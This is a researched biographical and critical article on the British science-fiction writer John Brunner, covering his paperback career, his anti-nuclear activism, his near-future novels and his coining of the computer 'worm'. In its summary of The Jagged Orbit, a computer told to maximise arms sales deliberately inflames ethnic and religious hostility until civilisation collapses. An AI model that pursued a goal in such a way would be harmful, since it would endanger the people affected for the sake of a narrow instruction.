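# John Brunner (1934–1995): the career of a British science-fiction writer who imagined networked societies

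## How did John Brunner start, and how did he live by writing paperbacks?

John Brunner (1934–1995) was an English writer, chiefly of science fiction. He sold his first novel at 17 and wrote nearly a hundred books, by the count in Barratt's *Obituary* (1995). Readers remember him mainly for four long novels about the near future, of which the best known are *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968) and *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). *Stand on Zanzibar* won the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) vote on each year. *The Shockwave Rider* is the source of the term "worm" for a program that copies itself across a network. Before the first of the four came out, he spent a decade earning his living from short, quickly written novels, most of them for a single American paperback publisher.

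### A teenager in the trade

When Brunner began, science-fiction writers sold mostly to magazines, and cheap paperbacks were only starting to offer a second market. *The John Brunner Archive*, the University of Liverpool's catalogue of his papers, records that at thirteen he sent a story to the British edition of *Astounding*, an American monthly. The story was rejected because that edition did not buy original material.

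Brunner sold his first book, *Galactic Storm* (1951), to Curtis Warren, a down-market British paperback firm. Between opening in 1948 and collapsing in 1954, the firm published over 500 novels, 98 of them science fiction. It fixed the length of its novels in advance, at 24 or 32 pages in the early days, 112 or 128 from 1950, and 160 from 1953, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Curtis Warren* entry. *Galactic Storm* appeared under the house name "Gill Hunt", a pseudonym that belonged to the publisher, who could put it on anybody's work. Four other men also wrote as Gill Hunt, according to the encyclopedia's *Hunt, Gill* entry. Readers who enjoyed the book therefore had no way of finding the author's next one, and Brunner could not build a reputation on it.

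In Hachette Australia's summary of *Galactic Storm*, a young genius's supercomputer reveals that global warming will melt half the world's ice-caps within fifty years, and an expedition to the South Pole then uncovers a sinister extraterrestrial scheme. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the novel about as routine as the others under the Gill Hunt name, and Brunner later declined to acknowledge it. It would be generous to see the later Brunner in it already, though it shares his themes of computers and environmental ruin.

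In March 1953 the American magazine *Astounding* featured Brunner's story "Thou Good and Faithful", which he signed John Loxmith. That summer another American magazine, *Two Complete Science-Adventure Books*, ran "The Wanton of Argus", which he signed "K Houston Brunner", using his middle names. He was 18, and it was the earliest novel he later acknowledged, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Brunner, John* entry.

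Brunner then more or less stopped publishing. He had turned down two scholarships at Oxford, and from 1953 to 1955, according to the dates in Washington University's *John Kilian Houston Brunner Typescript*, he served as an officer in the Royal Air Force. The University of Liverpool catalogue calls these two years unhappy. After his discharge he could not live on what his stories earned, so he took a full-time job with a publishing house and wrote when he could. He published one story in 1955 under the name Trevor Staines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes him as "always bitterly articulate" about the difficulty of making a living as a writer.

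He stayed active in fandom, the organised community of science-fiction readers. Fancyclopedia's *John Brunner* page lists him at conventions from 1952 and on the committee of the 1957 Worldcon in London. Between 1954 and 1958 he published *Noise Level*, a fanzine (amateur magazine), for a society whose members circulated fanzines among themselves. He was also a regular at the Globe, the pub where London's science-fiction circle met, and swapped ideas there with Arthur C. Clarke and with E. C. Tubb, who had also written as Gill Hunt. Readers, writers and editors in this small community knew one another. Readers' opinions reached magazines quickly through letters and polls, and in 1956 they helped Brunner considerably.

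### "Fair" and Keith Woodcott

In late 1955 Brunner offered a story, "Fair", to Ted Carnell, who edited the British magazine *New Worlds*. Its hero, Alec Jevons, is a former test pilot, half English and half Russian, who hid his parentage when he applied for the job. He has lost his career and his wife, and he lives in a Britain so frightened that "the sun reminds you of the hydrogen bomb". He drifts into a huge mechanised fairground where crowds go to forget themselves. One booth offers "total sensory identification", which lets customers live through an experience as somebody else. Jevons suffers with a Malay pearl diver, shares the love of an African couple, and speaks Russian without fear of reprisal. The technology began as a training aid for intelligence work, and the fair uses it to acquaint visitors with the people they hate. Jevons ends up as the fair's emissary. The review site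 Science Fiction Ruminations points out that this use of the technology is unusual, because most stories of the period about immersive media treat the machine as a trap.

In the University of Illinois Press' *Jad Smith Q&A on SciFi author John Brunner*, Jad Smith, who wrote a book on Brunner, says Carnell disliked "Fair" and took it only to fill out an issue. Carnell insisted on a pseudonym, which reportedly came out of the phone book, and the story appeared in March 1956 under the name Keith Woodcott. It drew many admiring letters and came second in the readers' poll. When Carnell listed the results, he printed Brunner's real name beside the story by mistake, which Brunner thought very funny.

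He also kept the name Keith Woodcott. Five years later he was selling so many novels to one American publisher, Ace Books, that he risked overexposure, so he used the name again for some of them. Smith suspects it was also a private joke, which seems likely enough, though the commercial reason is sufficient explanation. Ace published four Woodcott novels between 1961 and 1965, never more than one a year. A commenter at Science Fiction Ruminations recalls that the American writer Mike Resnick, who could not stand Brunner's work, admired the Woodcott novel *I Speak for Earth* as a forgotten masterwork and was astonished to learn who had written it.

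The dread of the hydrogen bomb that Brunner expressed in "Fair" soon led him into politics. In 1957 he joined a national council that campaigned against nuclear tests, and Barratt describes him as a leading member of the Hampstead group from which the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew early in 1958. That Easter several thousand people took part in a four-day march from Trafalgar Square to the nuclear weapons establishment at Aldermaston in Berkshire, 52 miles away. (The University of Liverpool catalogue wrongly dates this first march to 1959.) Brunner marched too, according to London CND's *H-Bombs are still thundering*, and he had written the marchers a song. *The H-Bomb's Thunder* (1958) sets new words to the tune of "Miner's Lifeguard" and opens: "Don't you hear the H-bomb's thunder / Echo like the crack of doom?" It became the movement's anthem. With his wife Marjorie, whom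 he married in 1958, and Dora Black, Bertrand Russell's former wife, he organised CND caravans into Europe. He went to a peace congress in Moscow as a CND observer and met the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. He also protested against the USSR's largest nuclear test, and his invitations to the Russian embassy then stopped. Thirty years later he turned the early days of the campaign into a novel, *The Days of March*.

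### Twenty-seven books for Ace

In the same period Brunner returned to writing full-time, thanks to a contract for *Threshold of Eternity*, one of the first novels he placed with Ace.

At Ace, the publisher A. A. Wyn and the editor Donald A. Wollheim put two short novels into one paperback, with one printed upside down so that the reader flipped the book over to start the second. An Ace Double cost 35 cents. The limits of paper and glue kept the whole volume under about 100,000 words, or roughly half that for each author. A typical Double from 1960, listed in *Ace Doubles Collection*, joins 117 pages of Brunner's *The Skynappers* to 139 pages of Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer*. In the Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Jad Smith* (2021), Smith says that Brunner was arguably the better established of the two at the time. The format often paired a known writer with a newcomer, and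 the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ace Books* entry lists Samuel R. Delany, Ursula K. Le Guin and Roger Zelazny among those whose first or early novels came out in the series.

Andrew Liptak writes in Kirkus Reviews that in 1958 Ace went from publishing a science-fiction double every other month to publishing one every month. Each double contained two short novels, so Ace now needed 24 a year. This suited Brunner, who could write fast.

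Brunner published 33 titles from 1959 to 1965, or about one every eleven weeks. Ace published 27 of them. The checklist in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists four in 1959, four in 1960, two in 1961, four in 1962, six in 1963, two in 1964 and five in 1965. The other six were novels from other publishers. All six of the 1963 Ace titles were halves of doubles, and two of that year's volumes had a Brunner novel on both sides. If Ace kept to its monthly schedule, he supplied about a quarter of the series that year.

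Brunner published a novel about every eleven weeks for seven years, but not all of them were new. At least eleven of the 27 had already run in British or American magazines, which let him sell the same work twice. *The Space-Time Juggler* (1963) had appeared ten years earlier as "The Wanton of Argus". Another, *Times Without Number*, combined separate stories about a world in which the Spanish Armada won. He later revised eleven of the Ace novels for new editions, often under new titles. *Slavers of Space* became *Into the Slave Nebula*, and *The 100th Millennium* became *Catch a Falling Star*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction doubts that the revisions always improved the books, though Smith thinks they improved *Catch a Falling Star*.

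Brunner talked about money more openly than most writers. Cross's *Vector* (2011), an index to the magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, lists his article "The Economics of SF" in the January 1966 issue. Kirkus Reviews reports that in the later 1960s Ace rarely paid its authors an advance of more than $1,500 for a novel, and that they often had to wait for the cheque. If the same ceiling applied to Brunner's earlier books, 27 of them brought in at most about $40,000 in advances over seven years, or a little under $6,000 a year. He also had income from magazine fees, foreign editions and the six other novels. This rough estimate helps explain his pace, since a writer on those terms could not afford to spend a year on one book.

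The exchange rate made the arrangement worthwhile. The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations, drawing on Smith's book, notes that dollars went a long way in Britain. A reader in the same discussion says Ace paid about four times what a British publisher offered, but gives no accounts to back the figure, so it is best taken as an impression. The same reader says the American money paid for Brunner's house in Hampstead, at a time when other writers for Carnell's magazines barely earned enough to live on.

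Brunner had complaints about Ace besides the pay. Its editors cut novels to fit the format, and he was among the authors who objected to the damage. Late in his time there, he found that a rival, Pyramid Books, paid about as well and edited more carefully. He also claimed that Ace had withheld a sum equal to a year of his mortgage payments, though Ace apparently paid in the end.

### Journeyman work?

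Most of these books were space opera, adventure fiction set among spaceships, alien worlds and galactic empires. In *Sanctuary in the Sky* (1960), quarrelling human cultures can meet in peace only on a vast artificial habitat that none of them built. A mild stranger arrives, vanishes into it, and turns out to be from Earth. The habitat is an ancient starship that Earth still owns, and he has come to take it back. Three other novels follow the survivors of the planet Zarathustra, whose sun explodes. Three thousand ships scatter a few million refugees over whatever worlds they can reach. Seven centuries later, their descendants have fallen back into barbarism, and an interstellar corps keeps outsiders away so that each society can develop by itself. These books have plenty of chases, but the premise also let Brunner invent a different society each time and explore how it worked.

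Smith told the University of Illinois Press that critics tend to make two mistakes, dismissing this early fiction as the work of a competent journeyman and treating *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968) as a stroke of genius that nobody could have foreseen. His best example is *Meeting at Infinity* (1961), an Ace Double with several viewpoints, intersecting plots, and a false protagonist, a character whom the reader takes for the hero until the story shows otherwise. Smith calls it "arguably a trial run" for *Stand on Zanzibar*.

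Smith has a good case on technique. A writer who means to keep many characters and plots going at once has to practise somewhere, and failure mattered less in a 35-cent paperback. But *Meeting at Infinity* is one book out of 27, and Smith himself told the Middletown Public Library that some of the doubles are much better than others. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction praises the Ace novels for a different reason, reporting that some readers still find them Brunner's most relaxed and fluent work and crediting him with applying "formidable craft" to modest goals. On that view they are good because they are entertainments, whether or not they led to a later masterpiece. Brunner was harsher than either, and came to describe such adventures as naive.

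The clearest signs of a change came in two novels he wrote for Ballantine, another American paperback house. *The Whole Man* (1964) began as magazine stories from 1958 and 1959. Brunner had often turned magazine work into books, but this time he fundamentally rewrote the stories and added a great deal. Gerald Howson, a physically deformed youth in a near-future England, proves to have greater telepathic power than anyone before him. He must come to terms with his own body and loneliness, rather than defeat an enemy as he would in an adventure novel, and he gradually learns to heal disturbed minds by using his gift as a kind of psychiatry. The book was a Hugo nominee in 1965, and the London firm Faber and Faber published it in hardback as *Telepathist*.

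Brunner set himself a harder technical problem in *The Squares of the City* (1965), a political thriller built on a real chess game between the nineteenth-century masters Wilhelm Steinitz and Mikhail Chigorin. A city serves as the board, two of the characters are the players, and others are the pieces. Smith describes the conflict as a class war that the city's rulers fight through urban planning. Because the game fixes the order of events, characters must act when their pieces move, whether or not they have a reason to. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the result respectable but stiff, and suggests the stiffness may have been unavoidable.

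Even so, *The Squares of the City* earned him a second Hugo nomination in 1966. These two novels support Smith's belief that Brunner was working towards something. They also needed more room than Ace had given him, since a portrait of one man's slow recovery, or a plot with a character for every important chessman, does not fit easily into half of a paperback. The more ambitious novels did not yet pay well enough to replace writing for Ace, which published five of his other novels in the same year as *The Squares of the City*.

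## Why did he turn to long experimental novels, and how were they received?

By the late 1960s Brunner no longer believed in the bright futures that space opera took for granted. He explained why in a speech to a Swedish convention, printed as "Through a Glass Darkly" in Vector (1972), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA). He argued that science fiction had inherited a nineteenth-century faith that expansion was progress. Two world wars and the atomic bomb had shaken that faith, and then people found that even well-meant inventions did harm. Saving infants made famine more likely, and spraying orchards left birds' nests full of broken eggs. He thought a writer who wanted to portray a happy future now had to start from dirt, disease and prejudice, and show what special cause had averted the worst. Brunner called himself rationally a pessimist but "congenitally an optimist".

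He gave the speech four years after *Stand on Zanzibar* came out, so it may be tidier than his thinking when he planned the book. But it fits the novel well, including the ending.

### Clippings, then memory

Smith told the Middletown Public Library that Brunner began by reading *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, by the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. He was struck by its account of another Canadian scholar, Harold Innis, who set his material side by side and left readers to find the connections. Brunner liked this method enough to open the novel with McLuhan's remark that Innis offers "no consumer packages", only "do it yourself kits" (quoted in Stern, *From Technique to Critique*, 1976). It gave him the idea of a novel that would forecast a whole culture by putting current trends next to one another and extending them.

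Brunner clipped news articles for about two years. He then chose the documentary collage form that the American novelist John Dos Passos had used in his *USA* trilogy (1930–1936), where newspaper cuttings and other scraps of text interrupt the stories. To prepare, he reread a later Dos Passos novel, *Midcentury*. Then he put all the research aside and wrote from memory, treating the book as a thought experiment in which the things he had read could mix.

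Brunner's method depended on combining two current trends and asking what they would produce together. The novel's "hobby saboteurs" came from the idea of Peter Pan syndrome, in which adults never grow up, and from reports of teenagers who vandalised things for fun. Extending each trend separately would have given him more childish adults and more vandalism. By combining them, he imagined adults who kept up the teenagers' pastime in a more dangerous form, committing horrifying violence for recreation, with no political aim. One minor character makes a living by selling them explosives.

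Smith credits this method of crossing two trends with many of Brunner's most accurate predictions and some of his strangest. That mix is unsurprising, because the method is a good way to reach ideas that neither trend would suggest alone, but it doesn't show how likely those ideas are.

### Four kinds of chapter

The novel takes place in 2010, much of it in an overcrowded New York. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, it was perhaps the longest genre science-fiction novel to that date, apart from Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965). Vector's *Stand on Zanzibar* (2008) describes its four interleaved series of chapters. "Continuity" carries the main story. "Context" supplies background, usually as an extract from a book or a transcript. "The Happening World" mixes lines of dialogue, advertising slogans and bits of articles to show what is going on at one moment. Each chapter of "Tracking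 with Closeups" follows one character, often somebody with little or no part in the main plot, through a crucial or typical event. There are 32 of these chapters, according to The Frumious Consortium's *Stand on Zanzibar by John Brunner* (2015).

The "Context" chapters broke with convention. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, had demanded that writers work in their background indirectly, but Brunner simply presented it, as Black Gate's *Here Comes Everybody* points out. Elsewhere he left readers to infer the background, in passages Stern calls "extrapolative puzzles". Stern's example is a Manhattan couple who have sold their apartment and must be out by six that evening or face arrest. The reader has to work out that overpopulation has caused a housing shortage, so the city has tightened its property laws, and former owners become trespassers as soon as a sale goes through so that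 the buyers can move in at once. The slang works in a similar way. People say "whale-dreck" instead of "bullshit", and one character wonders whether the word spread out of guilt after the last whales had gone.

The main story follows two room-mates. Norman House, a Black vice-president of the giant corporation General Technics, goes to Beninia, a poor African country that the company plans to develop. Donald Hogan is a mild white scholar whom the US government pays to read widely and connect what he learns. The army abruptly turns him into a trained killer and sends him to Yatakang, an Asian island state whose government has announced that it can produce genetically improved supermen. House and Chad Mulligan, a renegade sociologist, use a computer to help find out why the Beninians never fight. The Shinka, one of the country's peoples, carry a mutation that makes them give off a substance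 that suppresses aggression. By then Hogan has killed Sugaiguntung, the Yatakangi geneticist who might have been able to give the trait to everyone. Chemists could perhaps still synthesise the substance, and Mulligan is appalled that people may have to "take brotherly love out of an aerosol can".

This is the kind of special cause that Brunner later said a hopeful story needed. Stern objects on political grounds that Brunner could imagine a peaceful world only by using a scientific technique to alter human nature, with no part for politics. The reviewer in Vector defends the ending as powerful because the characters cannot reach the solution they have found. The two readings are compatible, and Mulligan himself states Stern's objection in the novel's closing pages, which suggests that Brunner was uneasy about the remedy too.

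### Standing room

The title *Stand on Zanzibar* comes from Brunner's calculation of how much land the world's population would need to stand on. According to Black Gate's *Big, Ambitious and Experimental*, he remarked that the 3.5 billion people alive in 1968 could stand shoulder to shoulder on the Isle of Man (221 square miles), and that the 7 billion he expected in 2010 would need Zanzibar (600 square miles). On the Isle of Man, each person would have a square roughly 40 centimetres on a side. Packed as tightly, 7 billion people would take up 442 square miles, leaving about a quarter of Zanzibar empty.

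Brunner's forecast of seven billion people in 2010 was too high by no more than 1 or 2 per cent. The world reached that number in 2011, according to the BBC article that Black Gate quotes. Whether or not he meant to, Brunner had allowed for population growth to slow. His forecast had the population doubling in 42 years, which requires growth of about 1.7 per cent a year. The rate in the late 1960s was about 2 per cent, and had it held, there would have been some 8 billion people by 2010.

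He was much less accurate about the effects of population growth. In the novel, governments respond with eugenics laws that decide who may have children, and crowding drives people Brunner calls "muckers" to run amok in the streets. The real population grew from 3.5 billion to 7 billion without general laws of that sort. The critic Adam Roberts, quoted in Vector, complained in 2006 that the premise had lost its force because overpopulation had not brought the world to a standstill.

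### A success that did not pay

*New Worlds* printed an extract from the novel in November 1967, according to Author Wars' *Stand on Zanzibar (Excerpt)*. Smith discovered from one of Brunner's letters that the publisher that had commissioned the book summarily rejected it. Brunner had some trouble placing it elsewhere. Doubleday, which had published his psychological thriller *Quicksand* the year before, brought it out in New York in 1968. Macdonald published the first British edition in 1969, which Author Wars' *Stand on Zanzibar* lists at 505 pages and 42 shillings. Epps (1969), in *Sci-fi Light Years Away*, reviewed the American paperback for the *Harvard Crimson* that December. It cost $1.65, nearly five times the price of an Ace Double at the start of the decade.

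Brunner had spent far longer on the book than on his paperbacks, but it earned him very little for three years, even while his reputation was growing. Smith believes he wrote erotic novels for money during this time. Two such books are attributed to him, one of them under the name "Ellis Quick", an anagram of "I sell quick". Smith has confirmed one of the two attributions.

He also kept writing other fiction quickly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's checklist has six new Brunner titles for 1969. Two had already appeared in magazines, and one began a series of three thrillers about a hero called Max Curfew. Theaker (2014), in *John Brunner by Jad Smith*, draws on Smith's book to argue that Brunner never graduated from what he called "fun-type" writing to "ambitious" writing. He rushed some books out to pay for the long stretches of work that others needed.

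### The prizes

Reference works give different dates for Brunner's awards, mostly because some use the year of publication and others use the year of the ceremony.

| Award | Book | First published | Presented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo Award, best novel | *Stand on Zanzibar* | 1968 | 1969 |
| BSFA Award | *Stand on Zanzibar* | 1968 | 1970 |
| BSFA Award | *The Jagged Orbit* | 1969 | 1971 |
| Prix Apollo (France) | *Stand on Zanzibar*, in French translation | 1968 | 1973 |

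Brunner won the Hugo for best novel at the Worldcon in St Louis on 31 August 1969 (the date given in Fancyclopedia 3's *1969 Best Novel Hugo*). He was the first British writer to win the prize. The Hugo Awards lists strong competition, including Samuel R. Delany's *Nova* and Alexei Panshin's *Rite of Passage*.

Sources disagree on the dates of Brunner's two BSFA awards. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *British Science Fiction Association Award* lists winners by the year in which the association made the award, and SF Gateway's *The BSFA Award-winners* (2014) gives the same two dates. Other accounts put the first award in 1969, the year of the Macdonald edition. The encyclopedia explains that people often date these awards by the year in which a book became eligible. The association was honouring an insider, since it had given Brunner the forerunner of the award in 1966 and he was its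 chairman by June 1972. The electorate was small, and a judging panel chose the winner in some early years, so the Hugo is better evidence of wide popularity.

### The quarrel with the New Wave

Some readers took *Stand on Zanzibar* for a typical product of the New Wave, the movement centred on *New Worlds* that favoured literary experiment over traditional science fiction. Several of the movement's own writers rejected it, treating it, in Theaker's summary, as a commercial and American appropriation of what they were doing. Theaker adds that Smith is firmly on Brunner's side and makes Michael Moorcock, who edited *New Worlds*, and the writers Brian Aldiss and Charles Platt look like "schoolyard bullies", so this account of the quarrel may be one-sided. Some people certainly disliked Brunner personally. An earlier review of *Telepathist* in *Vector* had mocked his goatee and his "wine-coloured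 corduroy jacket".

Smith argues that Brunner had begun his experiments before the New Wave existed, and that people linked his novels to it only because they were experimental. The early experiment of *Meeting at Infinity* (1961) supports him. The two sides also judged by different standards. M. John Harrison, who reviewed the novel in *New Worlds* in January 1969, called it "a satisfyingly complete vision" and did not doubt Brunner's ability to document a feasible future. But he complained of "a lack of metaphor", saying that Brunner could explain his world but had limited success in evoking it through images. That was a serious failing to a writer who prized imagery, but Brunner, who had spent two years on newspaper cuttings, had a different aim.

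A longer-lasting criticism is that the collage only decorates an ordinary adventure story. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the critic John P. Brennan observed that Brunner's techniques do not hide how orthodox the storytelling is. Aldiss wrote in 1986 that the "unlikely and unpleasant melodrama" eventually overwhelms the lively ideas, and placed the book "midway between pulp and social commentary". Roberts considered even the experimental part derivative, because Brunner had taken it from Dos Passos.

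This description of the plot is hard to dispute. A scholar becomes a deadly secret agent overnight and a businessman finds the secret of peace in a remote country, and either story could have filled half an Ace Double. The encyclopedia counters that the old-fashioned plotting helps readers, because it leads them to expect answers and carries them through detail that might otherwise defeat them. The reviewer in Vector calls the borrowing from Dos Passos "a steal for honorable purpose", since a form made of documents suits a writer who has an entire invented society to explain. The novelist Bruce Sterling, in a foreword that the Frumious Consortium quotes, points out that Dos Passos was writing a naturalistic book and Brunner was not. The technique therefore serves a different purpose in Brunner's novel, whose readers had to learn about its world from the cuttings, while Dos Passos's readers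 already knew the America in his.

Later readers have criticised the novel's treatment of women, which the first reviewers mostly passed over. A woman heads General Technics, but no woman is as central as House, Hogan or Mulligan. Many of the other women are "shiggies", single women who move from one man's apartment to the next, and there seem to be no male equivalents. One reader in the Vector discussion remarked that Brunner had missed feminism as completely as he had missed the personal computer.

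### *The Jagged Orbit* and *The Sheep Look Up*

*The Jagged Orbit* (1969), which Ace published in its more ambitious Science Fiction Specials series, is about race, guns and madness in the United States of 2014. Black enclaves and white America live under official apartheid, and a Mafia-like arms cartel, the Gottschalks, sells weapons to both by frightening each with the other. Its new product is a suit of armour with enough firepower to flatten a small city. The head of a huge mental hospital wants the whole country as patients. The novel's form reflects its theme of isolation. Some of its hundred chapters are tiny. The first two are "I-" and "-solationism", and the last two are "You-" and "-nification". A handful of isolated people, among them a white television journalist and a Black propagandist, end up in one room and uncover the cartel's scheme by talking face to face, which their society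 has almost given up doing. A computer's warning from the future helps them, and the ending is hopeful. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the novel occasionally powerful but too tightly plotted, and everyone's troubles do lead back neatly to the same few villains.

Brunner's *The Sheep Look Up* (1972) follows the United States through one year, month by month, as pollution destroys it. In Los Angeles, radio stations deny rumours that the sun is shining. Antibiotics given to farm animals have got into food and made infections resistant to treatment, pests survive every pesticide, and a mutated gut bacterium makes much of the country ill. The disasters make one another worse. Water is so short that people reuse it before it is properly sterilised, which keeps the epidemic going. Sick people cannot work, a pest ruins the harvest, food runs out, and the government imposes martial law.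 Austin Train, an environmental scientist who has gone into hiding as a garbage man, returns to plead on television for a different way of living, and a bomb planted by his own followers kills him. Another scientist, who has been using a computer model of the world to look for a remedy, reports that the planet can recover if humanity exterminates "the two hundred million most extravagant and wasteful of our species", then roughly the population of the United States.

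According to the encyclopedia, the loose plot gave Brunner room to set out his evidence almost as an essayist would, and the book is perhaps the most convincing of the four near-future novels. Smith describes it as a deliberate blend of science fiction and horror and is most impressed that Brunner foresaw the decline of bees. Stern admired its vision of catastrophe but thought Brunner's work would remain incomplete until he tried to describe a life worth having. This is a fair criticism of the novel by itself, but Smith thinks Brunner meant it as a warning. In the speech he gave that same year, Brunner hoped that the sight of the "sores and scabs on our body politic" might help people to "call the doctor".

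### Not the Club of Rome's

Readers often group these three novels with *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) as the "Club of Rome Quartet", after an international group that studied the world's long-term problems. One reader in the Vector discussion explained the books as responses to the club's 1972 report. Smith rejects the label, partly because the club, formed in 1968, attracted little attention until it published the report, and Brunner had written three of the four novels by then. Smith finds much better evidence for other influences: McLuhan and Innis on *Stand on Zanzibar*, the naturalist Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, and Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, which Brunner named as a source for *The Shockwave Rider*. Brunner also disliked people treating the books as a series, since they differ a good deal in style and theme.

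The dates settle the question of the name, but whether the novels belong together is less clear, and Brunner was not quite consistent about it. He wrote an essay on the making of *Stand on Zanzibar* for the May 1970 issue of the journal *Extrapolation*. Author Wars' *The Genesis of Stand on Zanzibar* gives the essay's full title, which includes the words "Digressions into the Remainder of Its Pentateuch". The Pentateuch is the first five books of the Bible, beginning with Genesis, so this is partly a pun. Still, two years before the club's report, he was willing to joke that the novel belonged to a set of five books.

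## What did he say about computers and networks, and how much did he foresee?

Each of the first three near-future novels has one powerful computer, which a corporation or cartel owns. In *Stand on Zanzibar*, Shalmaneser belongs to the corporation General Technics. The computer in *The Jagged Orbit* belongs to the Gottschalk arms cartel, and the one in *The Sheep Look Up* to a company that, as Stern puts it, makes "baby food and bullets". *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) has a network instead of a single machine. Everybody in North America depends on it, and the story is about people whose records other people control.

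### Shalmaneser

Hypothetical problems take up 95 per cent of Shalmaneser's running time at General Technics, and in these the computer has to accept whatever assumptions the programmers supply. For the Beninia project, the company switches it entirely to real-world planning, where new information has to agree with everything already in its memory, and it rejects the data on Beninia.

Shalmaneser's designers had hoped to build a conscious machine, and they disagree about whether they have succeeded. When a flippant programmer asks Shalmaneser whether it is conscious, it replies that nobody could check whether its answer was true. The company's experts would accept a bias as proof of consciousness if the facts in the machine's memory did not justify it. Chad Mulligan, the renegade sociologist, realises that Shalmaneser's rejection of Beninia is such a bias. Everything else in its memory shows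 human beings as warlike, and it does not believe that the Beninians can live as they do. Mulligan's conversation with the machine about the problem leads to the discovery of the Beninians' mutation.

The experts' test is weaker than Mulligan thinks, because a program that rejected any report too different from the rest of its data would behave the same way without being conscious. Shalmaneser's reply to the programmer seems sounder. Brunner is more convincing about the cause of the mistake. The machine is wrong about Beninia because its information comes from societies that fight, and more computing power would not have helped.

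The public in the novel treats Shalmaneser as the final authority and a kind of mechanical Messiah. Brunner answers with a Beninian folk tale. Villagers pay a rich old woman to name their lucky days, and she promises the trickster Begi good hunting in return for half of what he brings home. He comes back naked and empty-handed, and as her share he breaks up or gives away half of what she owns. After that the villagers make up their own minds. Stern connects the tale to both Shalmaneser and Beninia's neighbours, which still use a European computer centre to plan their economies.

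### The arms cartel's computer

In *The Jagged Orbit*, the Gottschalks, an arms cartel, tell their new computer to maximise arms sales. People buy weapons when they fear one another, so the computer uses patriotism, race, religion and language to maximise hostility. The plan backfires because the cartel's armoured suit makes its wearer so dangerous that people attack anybody who might be about to buy one. Seventy per cent of those rich enough to afford the suit die before they can order one, and technological civilisation ends in less than twenty years.

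The computer then sends its mind back in time, into the body of a man called Harry Madison, to find out why people buy weapons and how to sell them without this result. It cannot reconcile the two aims and breaks down, and its last message ends in a long string of "ha". Stern points out that Madison is the reverse of Shalmaneser, since an apparent person turns out to be a machine.

The time travel is fantastic, but the reasoning about the order does not depend on it. Nobody told the computer to destroy civilisation. It carried out its instructions competently, but the Gottschalks had left out a condition they took for granted, that customers must live long enough to pay.

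### The data-net

*Internet privacy as seen from 1975* (2019) quotes Brunner's acknowledgement that *The Shockwave Rider* derives "in large part" from *Future Shock* (1970), by the American journalist Alvin Toffler. The novel's title is also a homage, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Toffler, Alvin* entry. Toffler argued that rapid change was causing mental dislocation and collapse, according to Black Gate's *Disasterville U.S.A* (2017). Brunner used this idea to imagine an early twenty-first-century America where people change jobs, homes and friends so often that hardly anybody knows anybody else well.

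Nick Haflinger grows up poor and without parents until a secret government centre takes him in. It trains gifted children for the brain race that has replaced the arms race between the great powers. Saffo (1989), in *Consensual Realities in Cyberspace*, calls him the ultimate "phone phreak", after the hobbyists of the 1970s who explored the telephone system and made free calls. Haflinger comes to see his employers as immoral, escapes with a stolen code that lets him rewrite his identity at will, and spends six years on the run. According to the podcast Classic SF with Andy Johnson, he is a preacher in Toledo and then a wealthy computer consultant in Kansas City, where a student named Kate sees through him. Together they reach Precipice, a Californian town for refugees from an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco.

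He can change identities so easily because the data-net holds records on every citizen and company, and a personal code links each individual to their records. Anybody who alters the records under a code in effect alters the person. People with high-ranking codes can look into other people's lives and conceal their own, while everybody else knows that strangers hold information about them but cannot find out what it is. Gimon, in *Heroes of Cyberspace*, quotes a character's complaint that the net has "wished on most of us a brand-new reason for paranoia". Brunner objects more to this inequality than to the quantity of data, which is why the book ends as it does.

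The government also uses the net to steer opinion, through public betting pools called Delphi boards. They rest on the idea that when very many people guess at something none of them knows, their guesses cluster near the truth. Officials can learn from the odds what the public expects and will tolerate, and can rig them to change what it expects. This is clever propaganda, because people trust the odds as the judgement of others like themselves.

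The people of Precipice run a service of the opposite kind, called Hearing Aid. Anybody can telephone it and talk about anything to a listener who offers no advice and passes nothing on. Callers value it because any other conversation in the country may end up in somebody's file.

### The worm that nobody can kill

Programs that move or copy themselves through the net are common in the world of the novel. Brunner calls them tapeworms, and Haflinger has a talent for writing better ones than other people can. An early passage mentions a tapeworm that moves to a new part of the net whenever somebody enters a particular credit code, and killing it can take days or weeks. Another protects Hearing Aid from eavesdroppers.

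His last worm opens the government's hidden files to anybody who asks. Brunner explains why technicians cannot remove it. The worm grows by absorbing whatever it takes in, and it has already passed a billion bits. If somebody disables one segment, the worm sends out a duplicate "head" to collect a copy from another station and put it back. Technicians could stop the worm only by demolishing the net, which the country cannot run without.

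The files expose the corruption of the people in charge, and the novel closes with a vote on two propositions. The first is that a rich planet has no excuse for poverty and hunger and must abolish them. The second would forbid anyone from gaining an illicit advantage from the fact that people together know more than any one of them can. In the final line, Brunner asks readers how they voted.

Haflinger defends the secrecy of Hearing Aid and then abolishes secrecy elsewhere, which creates some tension. Brunner seems to distinguish between confidences that people choose to share and information that the powerful hold over others. This fits Smith's view, given in his Middletown Public Library interview, that Brunner saw corporate data collection as a threat to democracy as well as to privacy. Brunner is less convincing when he moves from disclosure to reform. Large leaks of government files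 since 2010 have caused scandals, but no country has remade itself as a result. Brunner may have had doubts too, because he ends the story before the votes are counted.

### Did Brunner invent the computer worm?

Brunner supplied the word "worm". The best evidence on whether he also invented the idea comes from two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California.

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that spread through the centre's hundred or so Alto computers, many of which stood idle at night. A segment of the worm checked one machine after another to see if it was free. If it was, the segment sent it a request to restart and then a copy of the program. When a segment disappeared, the others replaced it. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another made wake-up calls.

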